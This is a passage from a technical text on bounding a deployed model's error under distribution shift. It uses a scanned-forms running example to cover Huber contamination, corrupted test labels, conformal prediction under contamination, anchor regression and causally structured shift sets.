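Benchmarking provides some of the missing context by comparing the hidden variable with recorded ones. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed a version for regression that measures strength by partial R², the share of the remaining variation that an additional variable explains. *Anthropogenic landscapes and vector-borne disease dynamics*, a study of human pressure on the environment and disease in Colombia, uses partial R² to assess how strong a hidden confounder would have to be relative to the most influential measured one.

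A simpler method is to leave out each recorded confounder in turn and measure how far the estimate moves. *Perceived emotional support mediates the association between childhood family adversity and adolescent mental health* does this with British survey data and states the assumption that a hidden confounder has an impact comparable to a measured one's. Researchers cannot test that assumption with source data. They usually record the variables they expect to matter, which makes the assumption more credible, but they can also leave out an important variable because it is hard to measure.

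For the scanned forms, handwriting is a severe benchmark because all the errors fall on handwritten forms. The office manager expects their share to rise from 2% to at most 6%, a ratio of 3. If an equally harmful hidden feature became three times as common while the handwritten share stayed the same, the error would be at most 3.5%, which meets the requirement. But a benchmark for one hidden change does not cover several changes at once. If the handwritten share tripled and hard-to-read handwriting also became three times as common among handwritten forms, the combined ratio would be 9 and the bound would rise to 10.6%.

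In *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, Masten and Poirier (2017) consider conclusions that depend on two assumptions. A breakdown frontier is a curve that shows how far both can fail together before the conclusion no longer follows. In their application, the conclusion concerns the share of people who benefit from a treatment. The first assumption is random assignment, and its parameter limits how far hidden factors can change the probability of treatment. The second is that people would have the same rank in the outcome distribution with and without the treatment, and its parameter is the share of people for whom this may fail.

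Masten and Poirier apply the method to data on former child soldiers in northern Uganda and their wages. Weak enough conclusions held even when random assignment and the rank assumption failed together. Some stronger conclusions held under considerable failures of the rank assumption but not necessarily of random assignment, so researchers who want to defend them should concentrate on how children became soldiers. Varying one assumption at a time could have missed cases in which two moderate failures together overturn a conclusion.

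The running example has a similar frontier. Suppose a hidden feature becomes up to a times as common and the error rate at each value of the feature also rises by a factor of up to c. The deployment error then stays within 5% if

c · ab/(a + b − 1) ≤ 4.24

where 4.24 is 5% divided by the upper bound of 1.18%. With a = b = 3, the model can tolerate error rates 2.35 times as high at each value of the feature. With a = b = 5, it can tolerate only a factor of 1.5. The frontier shows the operator how much extra protection would come from ruling out one kind of change, but not which combination will occur.

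### Where the analogy fails

Confounding distorts data that already exist. Cornfield and colleagues knew that smokers had a ninefold risk, which needed an explanation, and other researchers could look for the supposed hormone in the same population. An operator who certifies a model before deployment knows the source error and the limit, but not whether the error will rise at all, so the fivefold rise in the running example is a margin rather than an observed increase.

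A study's treated and untreated participants also come from one population, and the sensitivity models assume that people with any given characteristics could have ended up in either group. This assumption rules out outcomes that are possible only in the unobserved group, which is why a finite Γ can make sense. A test set has no comparable connection to a future office, where a new form layout would put Q beyond every finite Γ or prevalence ratio. Bertsimas and colleagues relax the assumption in one direction by allowing weights of zero, so some observed outcomes can have no counterpart in the other group, but they still build the missing distribution entirely from observed outcomes.

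The amount of confounding in a finished study is also fixed, though unknown. A deployed model may face a different shift each month, so a Γ that was large enough in January may be too small by June. The operator can use labelled cases collected in January to measure what changed between the test and that month, whereas a researcher cannot measure a hidden confounder from the study's own data, however much there is.

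## What if a fraction of the data is arbitrary?

No finite Γ covers a form layout that never occurs in the source. Huber's contamination model does cover such cases, by limiting their share instead of their kind. It allows every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)P + εH

where ε is the contamination fraction and H can be any distribution. With ε = 4%, each case has a 96% chance of coming from P and a 4% chance of coming from H, which may consist of new layouts, blank pages or forms that someone designed to be misread.

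Peter Huber introduced the model in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964). He wanted to estimate the centre of a distribution from contaminated measurements, and his most robust estimators are compromises between the mean and the median. In *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Hampel (1992) credits the paper with the first general mathematical definition of an approximately valid statistical model.

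A total variation ball of radius ε contains all of Huber's distributions and some others. In Huber's model, every kind of case keeps at least 1 − ε of its source frequency, but in the total variation ball a kind of case can disappear if its source share is at most ε. Suppose a layout makes up 0.1% of the source forms and its publisher withdraws it. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions can be as small as 0.001, but Huber's model can't describe the change for any ε below 1, because every such mixture still contains the old layout.

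In Huber's model, chance also determines which cases come from H. In a sample of 10,000 with ε = 4%, H supplies about 400 cases, give or take 20, and they replace easy and hard cases alike. An adversary who can choose which 400 cases to replace is more dangerous, because he can remove the cases the model got wrong.

### Contaminated deployment and contaminated test data

Suppose the test data are clean and 4% of deployment cases are arbitrary. The deployment error is then

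(1 − ε)p + ε · (error rate under H) ≤ (1 − ε)p + ε

With p = 1%, the worst-case error rate is 0.96 · 1% + 4% = 4.96%. Among 10,000 deployment cases, about 9,600 come from P and produce about 96 errors. The other 400 could all be errors, for a total of about 496.

Now suppose the test data are contaminated and deployment is clean. The error rate in the test data, p, is a mixture of the clean error rate and the error rate under H. The latter cannot be negative, so

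p ≥ (1 − ε) · (clean error rate), and therefore clean error rate ≤ p/(1 − ε)

With the same numbers, the limit is 1%/0.96, or about 1.04%. The model reaches this limit if it read all 400 contaminated test forms correctly, so that all 100 errors fell among the 9,600 clean ones.

The two limits differ so much because arbitrary cases can add errors in deployment, while in the test data they can only dilute the model's errors on clean cases. Dilution has little effect when errors are rare. The clean distribution satisfies the earlier density-ratio cap around the contaminated one, with Γ = 1/(1 − ε), so errors can be at most 1.04 times as frequent on clean cases as in the test data.

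If 4% of both the test data and the deployment data are arbitrary, the limit is 0.96 · 1.04% + 4% = 5%. This equals p + ε, the bound for a total variation ball of radius ε. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two are connected because such a ball allows both deleting easy cases and adding bad ones.

### When the wrong labels hide the errors

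The 1.04% limit depends on contamination occurring at random. Test sets often violate this condition. For example, if annotators see the model's answer before entering their own, they may accept its mistakes on illegible forms, and those mistakes count as correct readings.

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, treat both situations. They published the work in 1995 as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. In contaminated sampling, whether a record is wrong does not depend on its true value. In corrupted sampling, it may. If an event has probability p in the observed data and at most a share ε of the records are wrong, its true probability lies between

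(p − ε)/(1 − ε) and p/(1 − ε) under contaminated sampling

p − ε and p + ε under corrupted sampling

with both intervals cut off at 0 and 1. For p = 1% and ε = 4%, the true error rate is at most 1.04% in the first case and at most 5% in the second. These limits are as tight as the assumptions allow, and more data would not narrow them.

Horowitz and Manski fix the distribution of the observed data and ask what the clean distribution could be. They contrast this with the usual question in robust statistics, which is what the contaminated data could look like given a fixed clean distribution. Correcting for contaminated test data means answering their question, whereas certifying for contaminated deployment means answering the usual one.

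The difference matters most for averages of quantities with no upper limit, such as delays. Before the data are collected, 4% contamination can raise the mean delay by any amount. Once the delays are known, the clean mean under contaminated sampling is at most the mean of the longest 96% of them, which is finite whenever the observed mean is. Under corrupted sampling, the clean mean has no finite upper limit, because a wrong record may have replaced an arbitrarily long delay.

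### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of a statistic is the share of bad data that can make it worthless. Frank Hampel and his co-authors define it as the largest share the statistic tolerates before bad data can drive it to the edge of its possible range. David Donoho and Huber define it as the smallest share that can do this. Horowitz and Manski note that the two definitions differ by only 1/n in a sample of n cases.

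Five delays of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 minutes have a mean and median of 3. Changing the last delay to 5 million minutes raises the mean to about a million but leaves the median at 3. A single delay can move the mean without limit, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as the sample grows. Moving the median without limit requires changing three of the five delays, and in large samples the median's breakdown point is one half.

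This definition suits error rates badly because they always lie between 0% and 100%. Under contaminated deployment, the limit (1 − ε)p + ε reaches 100% only at ε = 100%, and the model is useless long before then. Horowitz and Manski's version also counts a lower limit of 0% as breakdown, so an observed error rate of 1% has a breakdown point of 1%, where every observed error could be a faulty record. Neither number depends on the 5% requirement, so the useful breakdown point for a certificate is the ε at which that requirement fails.

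| What is arbitrary | Largest possible error | At p = 1%, ε = 4% | Breakdown point for a 5% limit, from p = 1% | From p = 1.18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random share of deployment cases | (1 − ε)p + ε | 4.96% | 4.04% | 3.87% |
| A random share of test cases | p/(1 − ε) | 1.04% | 80% | 76.4% |
| Test cases whose errors depend on the case | p + ε | 5.00% | 4.00% | 3.82% |

The last column uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, so it allows for sampling error. An adversary who sees the finished sample before replacing cases is slightly stronger than the last row assumes. The original sample could have contained about 460 errors and still met the requirement. Since 100 are visible, the requirement still holds if this adversary hid up to about 360, or 3.6% of the sample.

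### Prediction sets under contamination

Coverage shows the same asymmetry. Let α be the miscoverage level, the share of cases in which the prediction set may miss the correct answer, here 5%. If a threshold has coverage β under P and a share ε of deployment cases is arbitrary, deployment coverage can fall to (1 − ε)β. To keep it at 1 − α, the analyst needs

β = (1 − α)/(1 − ε)

For ε = 4%, this moves the threshold from the 95% quantile of the scores to the 98.96% quantile.

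When ε exceeds α, a prediction set can guarantee coverage of 1 − α only by containing every possible answer for every possible input, which makes it uninformative. If the set leaves out one answer for one input, H may consist entirely of that input with that answer, and coverage is then at most 1 − ε, which is below 1 − α.

Contaminated calibration data do much less harm to coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove that miscoverage on clean deployment cases is at most α/(1 − ε). When calibration cases are drawn independently from one mixture, ordinary conformal prediction misses at most a share α of new cases from that mixture. A new case is clean with probability 1 − ε, so (1 − ε) times the miscoverage on clean cases is at most α, which gives the bound. With α = 5% and ε = 4%, the bound rises from 5% to 5.21%. If half the calibration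 data were arbitrary, it would be 10%. An analyst who knows ε can restore the original guarantee by using α(1 − ε) as the target, which is 4.8% when ε = 4%.

This argument fails if hard calibration cases are more likely to be wrong. We then know only that the clean distribution is within a total variation distance of ε from the observed one, and coverage can drop by up to 4 percentage points.

Barber and colleagues also give a general bound for data that drift over time. The analyst assigns each calibration case a fixed weight, typically higher for recent cases. If the cases are independent, the loss of coverage is at most twice the weighted average of their total variation distances from the deployment case. The factor of two appears because the proof swaps a calibration case with the deployment case, which changes the distribution in two places. If every distance is 0.04, the bound is about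 8 percentage points. On records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. Very low weights reduce the effective number of calibration cases and widen the intervals. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone using the method implicitly assumes the weighted average distance is small.

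### How contamination changes coverage and interval length

Whether contaminated calibration data raise or lower coverage depends on their scores. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, show that coverage on clean cases is at least

1 − α − ε · E[F₂(q) − F₁(q)]

where q is the threshold, and F₁(q) and F₂(q) are the shares of clean and contaminating scores at or below it. Setting F₂(q) to 1, its largest value, and solving for the coverage gives Barber and colleagues' bound. If the contaminating scores tend to be higher than the clean ones, F₂(q) is at most F₁(q) and coverage stays at or above 95%. The threshold is then higher than necessary and the prediction sets are too large.

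Clarkson and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10N, a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with real human labelling errors. Ordinary conformal prediction had coverage well above its target. Their correction, which adjusts the threshold for the label noise, brought coverage closer to the target and made the prediction sets smaller. The wrong labels did not hide the model's errors here, but they could if annotators were shown the model's answers.

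Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, measure the cost in interval length. For a fixed model and a large calibration sample, contamination can move the threshold anywhere between two quantiles of the clean scores:

(1 − α − ε)/(1 − ε) and (1 − α)/(1 − ε)

For α = 5% and ε = 4%, these are the 94.79% and 98.96% quantiles. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the interval can become about 1% shorter or 31% longer. The upper quantile equals the one needed to protect against contaminated deployment, because calibrating on a mixture gives valid coverage for that mixture, outliers included. If ε reaches α, arbitrary outliers can make the interval infinitely long, and therefore useless, while its coverage guarantee barely changes.

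Zhang and colleagues also allow for contaminated training data. They assume that replacing k of n training cases moves any prediction by at most L · k/n, so a contaminated share ε₁ contributes a term proportional to L · ε₁. The corresponding term for calibration data is inversely proportional to the density of clean scores near the threshold, because a small change in the quantile level moves the threshold a long way where scores are sparse. Neither term shrinks as the sample grows.

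### Losses without an upper limit

For a general loss, the worst case over Huber's set is

(1 − ε) · E_P[loss] + ε · (largest possible loss)

Error rates cause no difficulty here because the largest loss is 1. If the loss is a delay or a repair cost with no upper limit, the worst case is infinite for every positive ε, so every decision looks equally bad.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by separating common cases from extreme ones. They look for a bounded region, the bulk set, that contains at least a share 1 − γ of the source with confidence 1 − δ. One part of the sample determines the region's shape, for instance an ellipsoid around the mean. The other part, with m cases, determines its size. To allow for sampling error, the region must hold a share of at least

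1 − γ + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

of these m cases. With γ = δ = 5%, this requires at least 738 cases. Within the bulk set the largest loss is finite, so the worst case is too, and for common losses standard solvers minimise it quickly.

A bound on the full deployment loss also has to account for cases outside the bulk set. Chen and colleagues add a term that depends on a moment of the loss under the deployment distribution. For the second moment, the term is

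√(E_Q[loss²]) · √((1 − ε)γ + ε · (share of H outside the bulk set))

Suppose delays in the bulk set average 1 minute and never exceed 10, and let ε = 4% and γ = 2%. If the root mean square delay in deployment is at most 3 minutes, the mean deployment delay is at most about 1.8 minutes, wherever the contamination falls. (This calculation treats the average within the bulk set as known exactly.)

The drawback is that the assumption about the 3 minutes limits the delays H can produce, so H is no longer arbitrary, and source data cannot confirm the assumption. Chen and colleagues say that without deployment data, the theorem mainly shows how the risk breaks down into parts, because the true ε, the position of the contamination and the moment are generally unobservable.

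Their experiments test the decisions, not the certificate. In a simulated stocking problem with 10% or 20% of test demand coming from sudden surges, the method gave the best trade-off between average cost and variability. It also did best at predicting house prices in western California after training on prices in the east, with an average error 13% below that of a Wasserstein method. For the house prices, they chose ε by cross-validation within the eastern data. Moving from east to west changes the whole mix of houses, so this result supports the method for training robust models but gives little evidence of whether the chosen ε matched the shift.

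### Finding a defensible ε

Horowitz and Manski argue that anyone using robust statistics assumes a limit on the share of bad data, even if the limit is unstated. A breakdown point of 3.87% is useful only if we know whether the true share is above or below it. Horowitz and Manski quote a rule of thumb from Hampel and his co-authors, who consider 1% to 10% gross errors normal in routine data. In the running example, 1% contamination at deployment gives a certificate of 2.2%, and 10% gives 11.1%. The requirement is 5%, so we cannot tell from the rule of thumb whether the certificate meets it.

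For test data, an audit can replace the rule. Suppose a second team carefully relabels 1,000 randomly chosen forms from the test set and finds 10 wrong labels. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 1.7% of the test labels are wrong. If wrong labels may depend on the case, the true source error is at most 1.18% + 1.7%, or 2.9%. This holds with at least 90% confidence, because either of the two bounds could fail. Counting only the wrong labels that agree with a wrong prediction gives a tighter bound, since no others hide an error. If there are two of these among the 1,000 forms, the bound on the source error falls to 1.8%.

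However, an audit of the test labels provides no evidence about contamination in deployment. An operator can lower ε in deployment by checking each incoming form against the known layouts and sending unfamiliar ones to a person. If 10% of forms have a new layout and the check catches nine out of ten, about 1.1% of the forms that reach the model are new. The certificate is then 2.3%, provided the check lets all familiar forms through. The check's success rate on layouts that nobody has seen yet is also an assumption.

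Counting unfamiliar forms can also badly underestimate ε, because Huber's model requires the remaining forms to follow P. Suppose every form is of a familiar kind in the office where the handwritten share rises from 2% to 20%. The count of unfamiliar forms would be zero. But printed forms fall from 98% to 80% of the total, so the part that still follows P can make up at most 80/98 of the total, and the contamination fraction is 18.4%.

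## Does knowing which mechanisms can change give a more credible set?

In the office where the handwritten share rises to 20%, Huber's model treats 18.4% of the forms as arbitrary. An employee there would simply say that customers write by hand more often and nothing else has changed. In this description only one mechanism changes, where a mechanism is the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes. An analyst who knows which mechanisms can change can exclude every distribution in which any other mechanism changes.

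A ball around the joint distribution of inputs and answers makes no such distinction. In the KL ball just large enough for the error rate to rise from 1% to 5%, the worst distribution makes every misread form 5 times as frequent and every correctly read form 0.96 times as frequent. The handwritten share then rises from 2% to 6%, and the model misreads 84% of handwritten forms instead of half. This would require customers to favour exactly the forms that this model misreads. A second model with different weaknesses would have a different worst distribution in the same ball, even though the customers are the same.

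In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) object that such worst cases often depend only on how the losses are distributed.

### Letting only the mix of forms change

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. If the graph has no loops, the joint distribution is a product of mechanisms:

P(v₁, …, v_d) = Π P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ)

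The analyst builds a structured ambiguity set by replacing some of these factors and keeping the rest. Directional s-values restrict a shift to one variable in the same way.

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 test forms are handwritten and all 100 errors are among them. At 97.5% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the misread rate is 57.1% for handwritten forms and 0.04% for printed ones. Both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. If only the handwritten share h can change, the deployment error is at most

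h · 57.1% + (1 − h) · 0.04%

With the office manager's limit of 6% handwritten forms, this gives a certificate of 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for the KL ball that the same limit implies. The certificate meets the 5% requirement up to a handwritten share of 8.7%. At a handwritten share of 20%, the certificate is 11.5%, close to the actual error of 10%, while the matching KL ball gives 17%.

How much the restriction helps depends on how the shift is measured. It doubles the KL tolerance, but it doesn't lower the worst-case error under a density-ratio cap of 4. Under that cap, changing the mix alone can raise handwritten forms to 8% and the error rate to 4%, which is also the highest error rate that any change in the joint distribution can produce.

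The tighter certificate holds only if the two misread rates stay the same. If the new customers write less legibly than the old ones, the misread rate for handwritten forms could exceed 57.1%, and the certificate would no longer apply.

### Anchor regression

The handwriting example relied on the manager to say what could change. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, instead take the directions of possible shifts from variation in the source data. Their method needs an anchor, a variable that influences the others but is not influenced by them. The anchor might record each case's day, place or laboratory batch.

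Let X be the predictors, Y the outcome, H any hidden variables and A the anchor, all with mean zero. The structural model is linear:

(X, Y, H) = B · (X, Y, H) + M · A + noise

The matrix B contains the effects of X, Y and H on each other, and M contains the effects of the anchor A on them. The noise is independent of A. A shift replaces M · A with some vector v, whose effects spread through the system. B and the noise distribution stay the same.

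A model predicts Y by X · b and leaves a residual R = Y − X · b. Let R_A be the part of the residual that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients b that minimise

E_P[(R − R_A)²] + γ · E_P[R_A²]

For every b, this penalised loss equals the largest mean squared error over a set of shifts. The set contains only shifts in directions in which the anchor moved the source data, and each shift's squared size in any direction is at most γ times the mean squared movement in that direction. With a single anchor of variance 1, A can take any fixed value from −√γ to √γ.

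The proof uses the linearity of the model, which makes the residual under a shift v a weighted sum of the noise and v, with weights w that depend on b and B. The residual's mean square is E[(w · noise)²] + (w · v)². The first term equals E_P[(R − R_A)²], which the shift doesn't affect. The largest value of the second term over the set is γ times its mean in the source data, or γ · E_P[R_A²].

At γ = 1 the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so anchor regression is least squares. As γ goes to infinity, anchor regression approaches the instrumental-variables method of econometrics, which requires residuals that the anchor cannot predict. The coefficients in this limit are the causal effects of X on Y if the anchor affects Y only through X, is unrelated to the hidden causes, and moves X in enough directions to determine every coefficient. Anchor regression keeps its guarantee when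 the anchor also affects Y or H directly, but its coefficients then may not be causal effects.

For a worked example, let A, H and the two noise terms be independent with variance 1, and let

X = A + H + noise_X

Y = X + H + noise_Y

The residual is (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H + (1 − b)noise_X + noise_Y, so the penalised loss is

γ(1 − b)² + (2 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = (3 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table compares three choices of b when the anchor can move by up to 3 standard deviations (γ = 9).

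| Method | Coefficient b | Loss on source data | Largest loss for γ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.56 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 9) | 1.09 | 1.84 | 1.91 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Least squares uses X partly as a clue to H, which helps as long as most of the variation in X comes from the same sources as before. The causal coefficient does not use X this way, and its loss does not depend on A. If the anchor moves to a fixed value, least squares has the lowest loss of the three for values up to about 1.6, anchor regression at γ = 9 from there to about 4.5, and the causal coefficient beyond that. The best choice therefore depends on how large a shift the analyst expects.

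The ranking also depends on which variable shifts. If H takes the fixed value 3 and A varies as before, the loss is 5.2 for least squares, 8.5 for anchor regression and 10 for the causal coefficient. Protecting against shifts in the anchor has made the prediction more sensitive to shifts in H. Rothenhäusler and colleagues similarly warn that causal coefficients protect against changes in the predictors but not against changes in the outcome or its hidden causes.

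They tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The model predicts rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and the anchor is the date. They divided the records into five consecutive blocks and predicted each from the other four. A γ of about 2 gave the lowest 90% quantile of the daily squared error, which describes a bad day. This quantile was about 10% lower than with least squares. They chose this γ on the same held-out blocks used to measure the improvement, so 10% is probably somewhat optimistic.

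They recommend choosing γ by cross-validation, with each day's data kept entirely in either the training or the test part. As they note, this assumes that future differences between days will resemble past ones. If all variables are Gaussian, setting γ to 3.84, the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, minimises the 95% quantile of the mean squared error across values of the anchor. This too assumes that future values of the anchor come from the same distribution as past ones.

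### When the anchor is measured with error

The data may contain only imperfect measurements, called proxies, of an anchor such as a person's socioeconomic position. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) work out what happens when a proxy replaces the true anchor in the penalised loss.

With a single anchor of variance 1, let ρ be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor. The method then protects against shifts with a mean square of up to

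1 + (γ − 1)ρ

instead of γ. If half of the proxy's variance is measurement noise, an analyst who sets γ = 9 gets protection only up to 5. In the worked example the fitted coefficient becomes 1.14, and the penalised loss suggests a worst case of 1.86. If the anchor actually moves by 3 standard deviations, the loss is 1.94. The difference is small here, but the analyst can't calculate it, because the data on X, Y and the proxy do not in general determine ρ.

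A second proxy solves the problem if its noise is independent of the first's. Call the proxies W₁ and W₂. For a single anchor, Oberst and colleagues replace E_P[R_A²] with

E_P[R · W₁] · E_P[R · W₂] / E_P[W₁ · W₂]

Independent noise terms average out of all three products, so the expression equals the original penalty. With several anchors, each proxy needs as many components as there are anchors, and every kind of variation in the anchors has to show up in both proxies. If the anchors are income and education and neither proxy reflects education, the method protects against shifts in education no better than least squares does.

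### Fixing the patients and changing the tests

Anchor regression trains linear models to have a low squared error, but many operators have a finished nonlinear model and want to know how it will behave under a particular change. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) divide the variables into three groups. Immutable variables Z keep their distribution. The distribution of the mutable variables W given Z can change. All remaining variables keep their distribution given W and Z.

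The user chooses a share s of the population, and the method looks for the subpopulation of that size with the highest mean loss. It selects cases by a function h(W, Z) between 0 and 1 and computes

the largest value of E_P[h(W, Z) · loss] / s, subject to E_P[h(W, Z) | Z] = s for every value of Z

The constraint takes the same share from every group of patients, so the distribution of Z does not change. In effect, it caps the density ratio of the mutable variables at 1/s within each group.

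To estimate the worst case, Subbaswamy and colleagues train one model to predict the loss from W and Z, and a second to estimate, for each value of Z, the level that the predicted loss exceeds in a share s of cases. They select the cases above that level and correct the predicted losses using actual losses from data not used to train either model. With this correction, the estimate converges at the usual n^(−1/2) rate even if the two models converge more slowly, provided they are not too slow. The confidence intervals are valid only for large samples, which is a weaker guarantee than a finite-sample certificate.

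They applied the method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from emergency-department records. The data covered 278,947 visits to one hospital, 10,000 of which were used for evaluation. The mutable variable was whether a doctor had ordered a laboratory test, and the immutable ones were demographics and disease status. Searching over all patient characteristics instead, with s = 60%, produced a subpopulation whose ages differed substantially from those in the original population, a difference that a change in test ordering would not cause.

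A second hospital had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. The worst subpopulation reaches a 23% ordering rate at s = 39%. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which lay well within the 95% confidence interval.

This is encouraging, because a hospital can report its ordering rate before anyone labels its data. But the evidence comes from a single pair of hospitals, and accuracy is a weak measure of performance on a rare disease. Sepsis occurred in 2.1% of visits, and disease status was immutable, so a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate in every subpopulation.

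The size s can also be hard to interpret. Thams and colleagues show this with a simulated laboratory test. Half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. A model predicts the disease with 75% accuracy from the test result and whether a test took place.

We now let the testing policy change and take the worst 20% of each group. Since 27% of healthy patients were tested and 27% of sick patients were not, the worst 20% can consist entirely of tested patients in the healthy group and untested patients in the sick group. That subpopulation describes a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick patient. The same happens for any s below 27%. Fixing the patients removes the implausible changes in age, but the set still contains a policy that no hospital would adopt.

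### Shifts with named parameters

Thams and colleagues instead describe the change in each mechanism by a formula with a few parameters. For the laboratory test, they add a number to the log-odds of testing, the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds(test | disease status) = original log-odds + δ₀ + δ₁ · (1 if sick, 0 if healthy)

The parameter δ₀ raises or lowers testing for everyone, and δ₁ adds a further change for sick patients. Limits on δ₀ and δ₁ define the ambiguity set. Only the mechanisms that change need a model, and for binary variables any conditional distribution can be the starting point.

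The table shows the worst case for three sets of limits.

| Limits on the change in testing | Worst policy in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Practically none | every healthy patient tested, no sick patient | 16% |
| δ₁ between −1 and 1, no limit on δ₀ | nobody tested | 50% |
| δ₁ = 0, δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05 | overall testing falls from 50% to 30% | 69% |

Thams and colleagues propose that domain experts work through such a sequence, rejecting implausible policies and tightening the limits until the worst case looks realistic. The experts would see each worst policy together with its loss, so a developer who wants the model to pass could push for tighter limits until it does. Experts would be less open to that pressure if they judged the policies before seeing the losses.

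Finding the worst case is simple with one or two parameters. With dozens, the analyst can estimate the loss at each δ by reweighting the source data, but a few cases may get enormous weights, and searching for the worst δ is hard in general. Thams and colleagues therefore use a second-order approximation around the source distribution. For a single yes-or-no variable W with direct causes Z, and the same change δ in its log-odds for every case, it is

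E_δ[loss] ≈ E_P[loss] + δ · g + ½ · δ² · k

g = E_P[cov(loss, W | Z)]

k = E_P[cov(loss, (W − E_P[W | Z])² | Z)]

The analyst can estimate g and k from the source data without reweighting. The approximation remains quadratic with many parameters, and standard algorithms quickly find its maximum over all δ of length at most λ.

The approximation can understate the error rate enough to hide a failure to meet the requirement, as the scanned forms example shows. Let W indicate handwriting, which has no recorded causes. With 2% handwritten forms and an error rate of 1%, g is 0.0098 and k is 0.0094. At δ = 1, the approximate error rate is 2.5% and the exact one is 2.6%. At δ = 2, the handwritten share is 13%, and the approximate error rate of 4.8% meets the requirement, but the exact rate of 6.6% does not.

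A theorem by Thams and colleagues limits the approximation error to ½ · δ² times the largest change in k on the way from the source to the shifted distribution. For the forms at δ = 2, this limit is 6.5 percentage points. Adding it to the approximation gives a valid bound of 11.4%, far above the exact value. Evaluating the bound also requires k under the shifted distributions, so a calculation from source data alone gives an estimate, not a certificate.

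The largest test used computer-generated faces. Thams and colleagues simulated attributes such as age, baldness, glasses and lipstick from a known causal graph, then used an image generator to make matching faces. They trained a classifier to predict gender from the images and searched for changes in the other attributes, described by 31 log-odds parameters, that would lower its accuracy. They repeated the search on 100 validation sets and measured the true accuracy under each shift they found, using newly generated images. Accuracy before any shift was 91.2%.

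| Limit λ | Accuracy under the shift found by approximation | The approximation's own prediction | Reweighting's prediction for that shift | Accuracy under the shift found by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% |

At λ = 2, the approximation found a more harmful shift than the reweighting search in 96% of the runs and took 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14. In one typical result, the share of bald people among older women rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, which suggests that the classifier uses baldness as a sign of gender. At λ = 10, the reweighting search found a worse shift than the approximation, and the approximation's predicted accuracy was 18 points too low. Finding the shift by approximation and then predicting the classifier's accuracy under it by reweighting worked best, with an error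 of about 2 points even at λ = 10.

These results concern the search. The experiment couldn't test whether real shifts fall within the set, because the generator produced images from given attributes in the same way before and after every shift. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers changes in the relations between recorded attributes, but not changes in how people with the same attributes look. They also warn of false confidence if the chosen parameters leave out an important real change.

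### What the analyst now assumes

Each structured set replaces a general distance with more specific claims.

| Set | What can change | What must stay the same | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of forms | the handwritten share | the misread rate for each type of form | the largest handwritten share |
| Anchor regression | the size of the shifts that the anchor produces | the linear effects and the noise | γ |
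| Worst conditional subpopulation | the mutable variables, given the immutable ones | the immutable variables and all remaining mechanisms | the share s |
| Parametric set | the chosen mechanisms, by a set formula | all other mechanisms | the limit on δ |

The strength is still a radius, but it can refer to a quantity that people record. In the sepsis study, the overall log-odds of testing changed by 0.88 between the two hospitals. A hospital with records of its testing rates can judge whether a limit of 1 on that change is generous, which it could hardly do for a limit of 0.03 nats. In the bicycle study, the anchor's γ is harder to judge because it multiplies the unexplained differences between days.

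The graph matters because the same data can be split into factors in several ways. In a version of the laboratory example that includes age, doctors consider both age and disease when they order a test. Suppose an analyst leaves age out of the testing mechanism and changes only the probability of a test given the disease, while holding the distribution of age given testing and disease fixed. Thams and colleagues point out that the calculation still works, but the shift also changes the distribution of patients' ages, which a new testing policy could not do.

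The functional form also rules out some changes. With δ₁ = 0, the log-odds of testing change equally for sick and healthy patients, so the set leaves out a hospital that saves money by testing only patients who look seriously ill. Anchor regression assumes linearity, so a shift of 3 standard deviations has exactly three times the effect of a shift of one, even if the source data contain no shift that large.

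A mechanism assumed to be stable can change without any sign of it in the source data. If a new hospital buys its test kits from another manufacturer, the results for sick and healthy patients may change even though doctors order the test as before. Every policy in the parametric set, including the one with δ = 0, then predicts the wrong test results.

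## How large are real shifts compared with the radii in use?

The KL radii computed so far for the running example are small. With 10,000 cases, the sampling-error radius is 0.000135, the rule based on a 10% detection error probability gives about 0.00033, and the office manager's limit of 6% handwritten forms gives 0.027. We can check these radii against published failures, because each failure implies a minimum size for the shift that caused it.

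### A lower bound from every failure

Suppose a fixed model has an error rate p on source data and a higher rate q in deployment. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence of Q from P is at least

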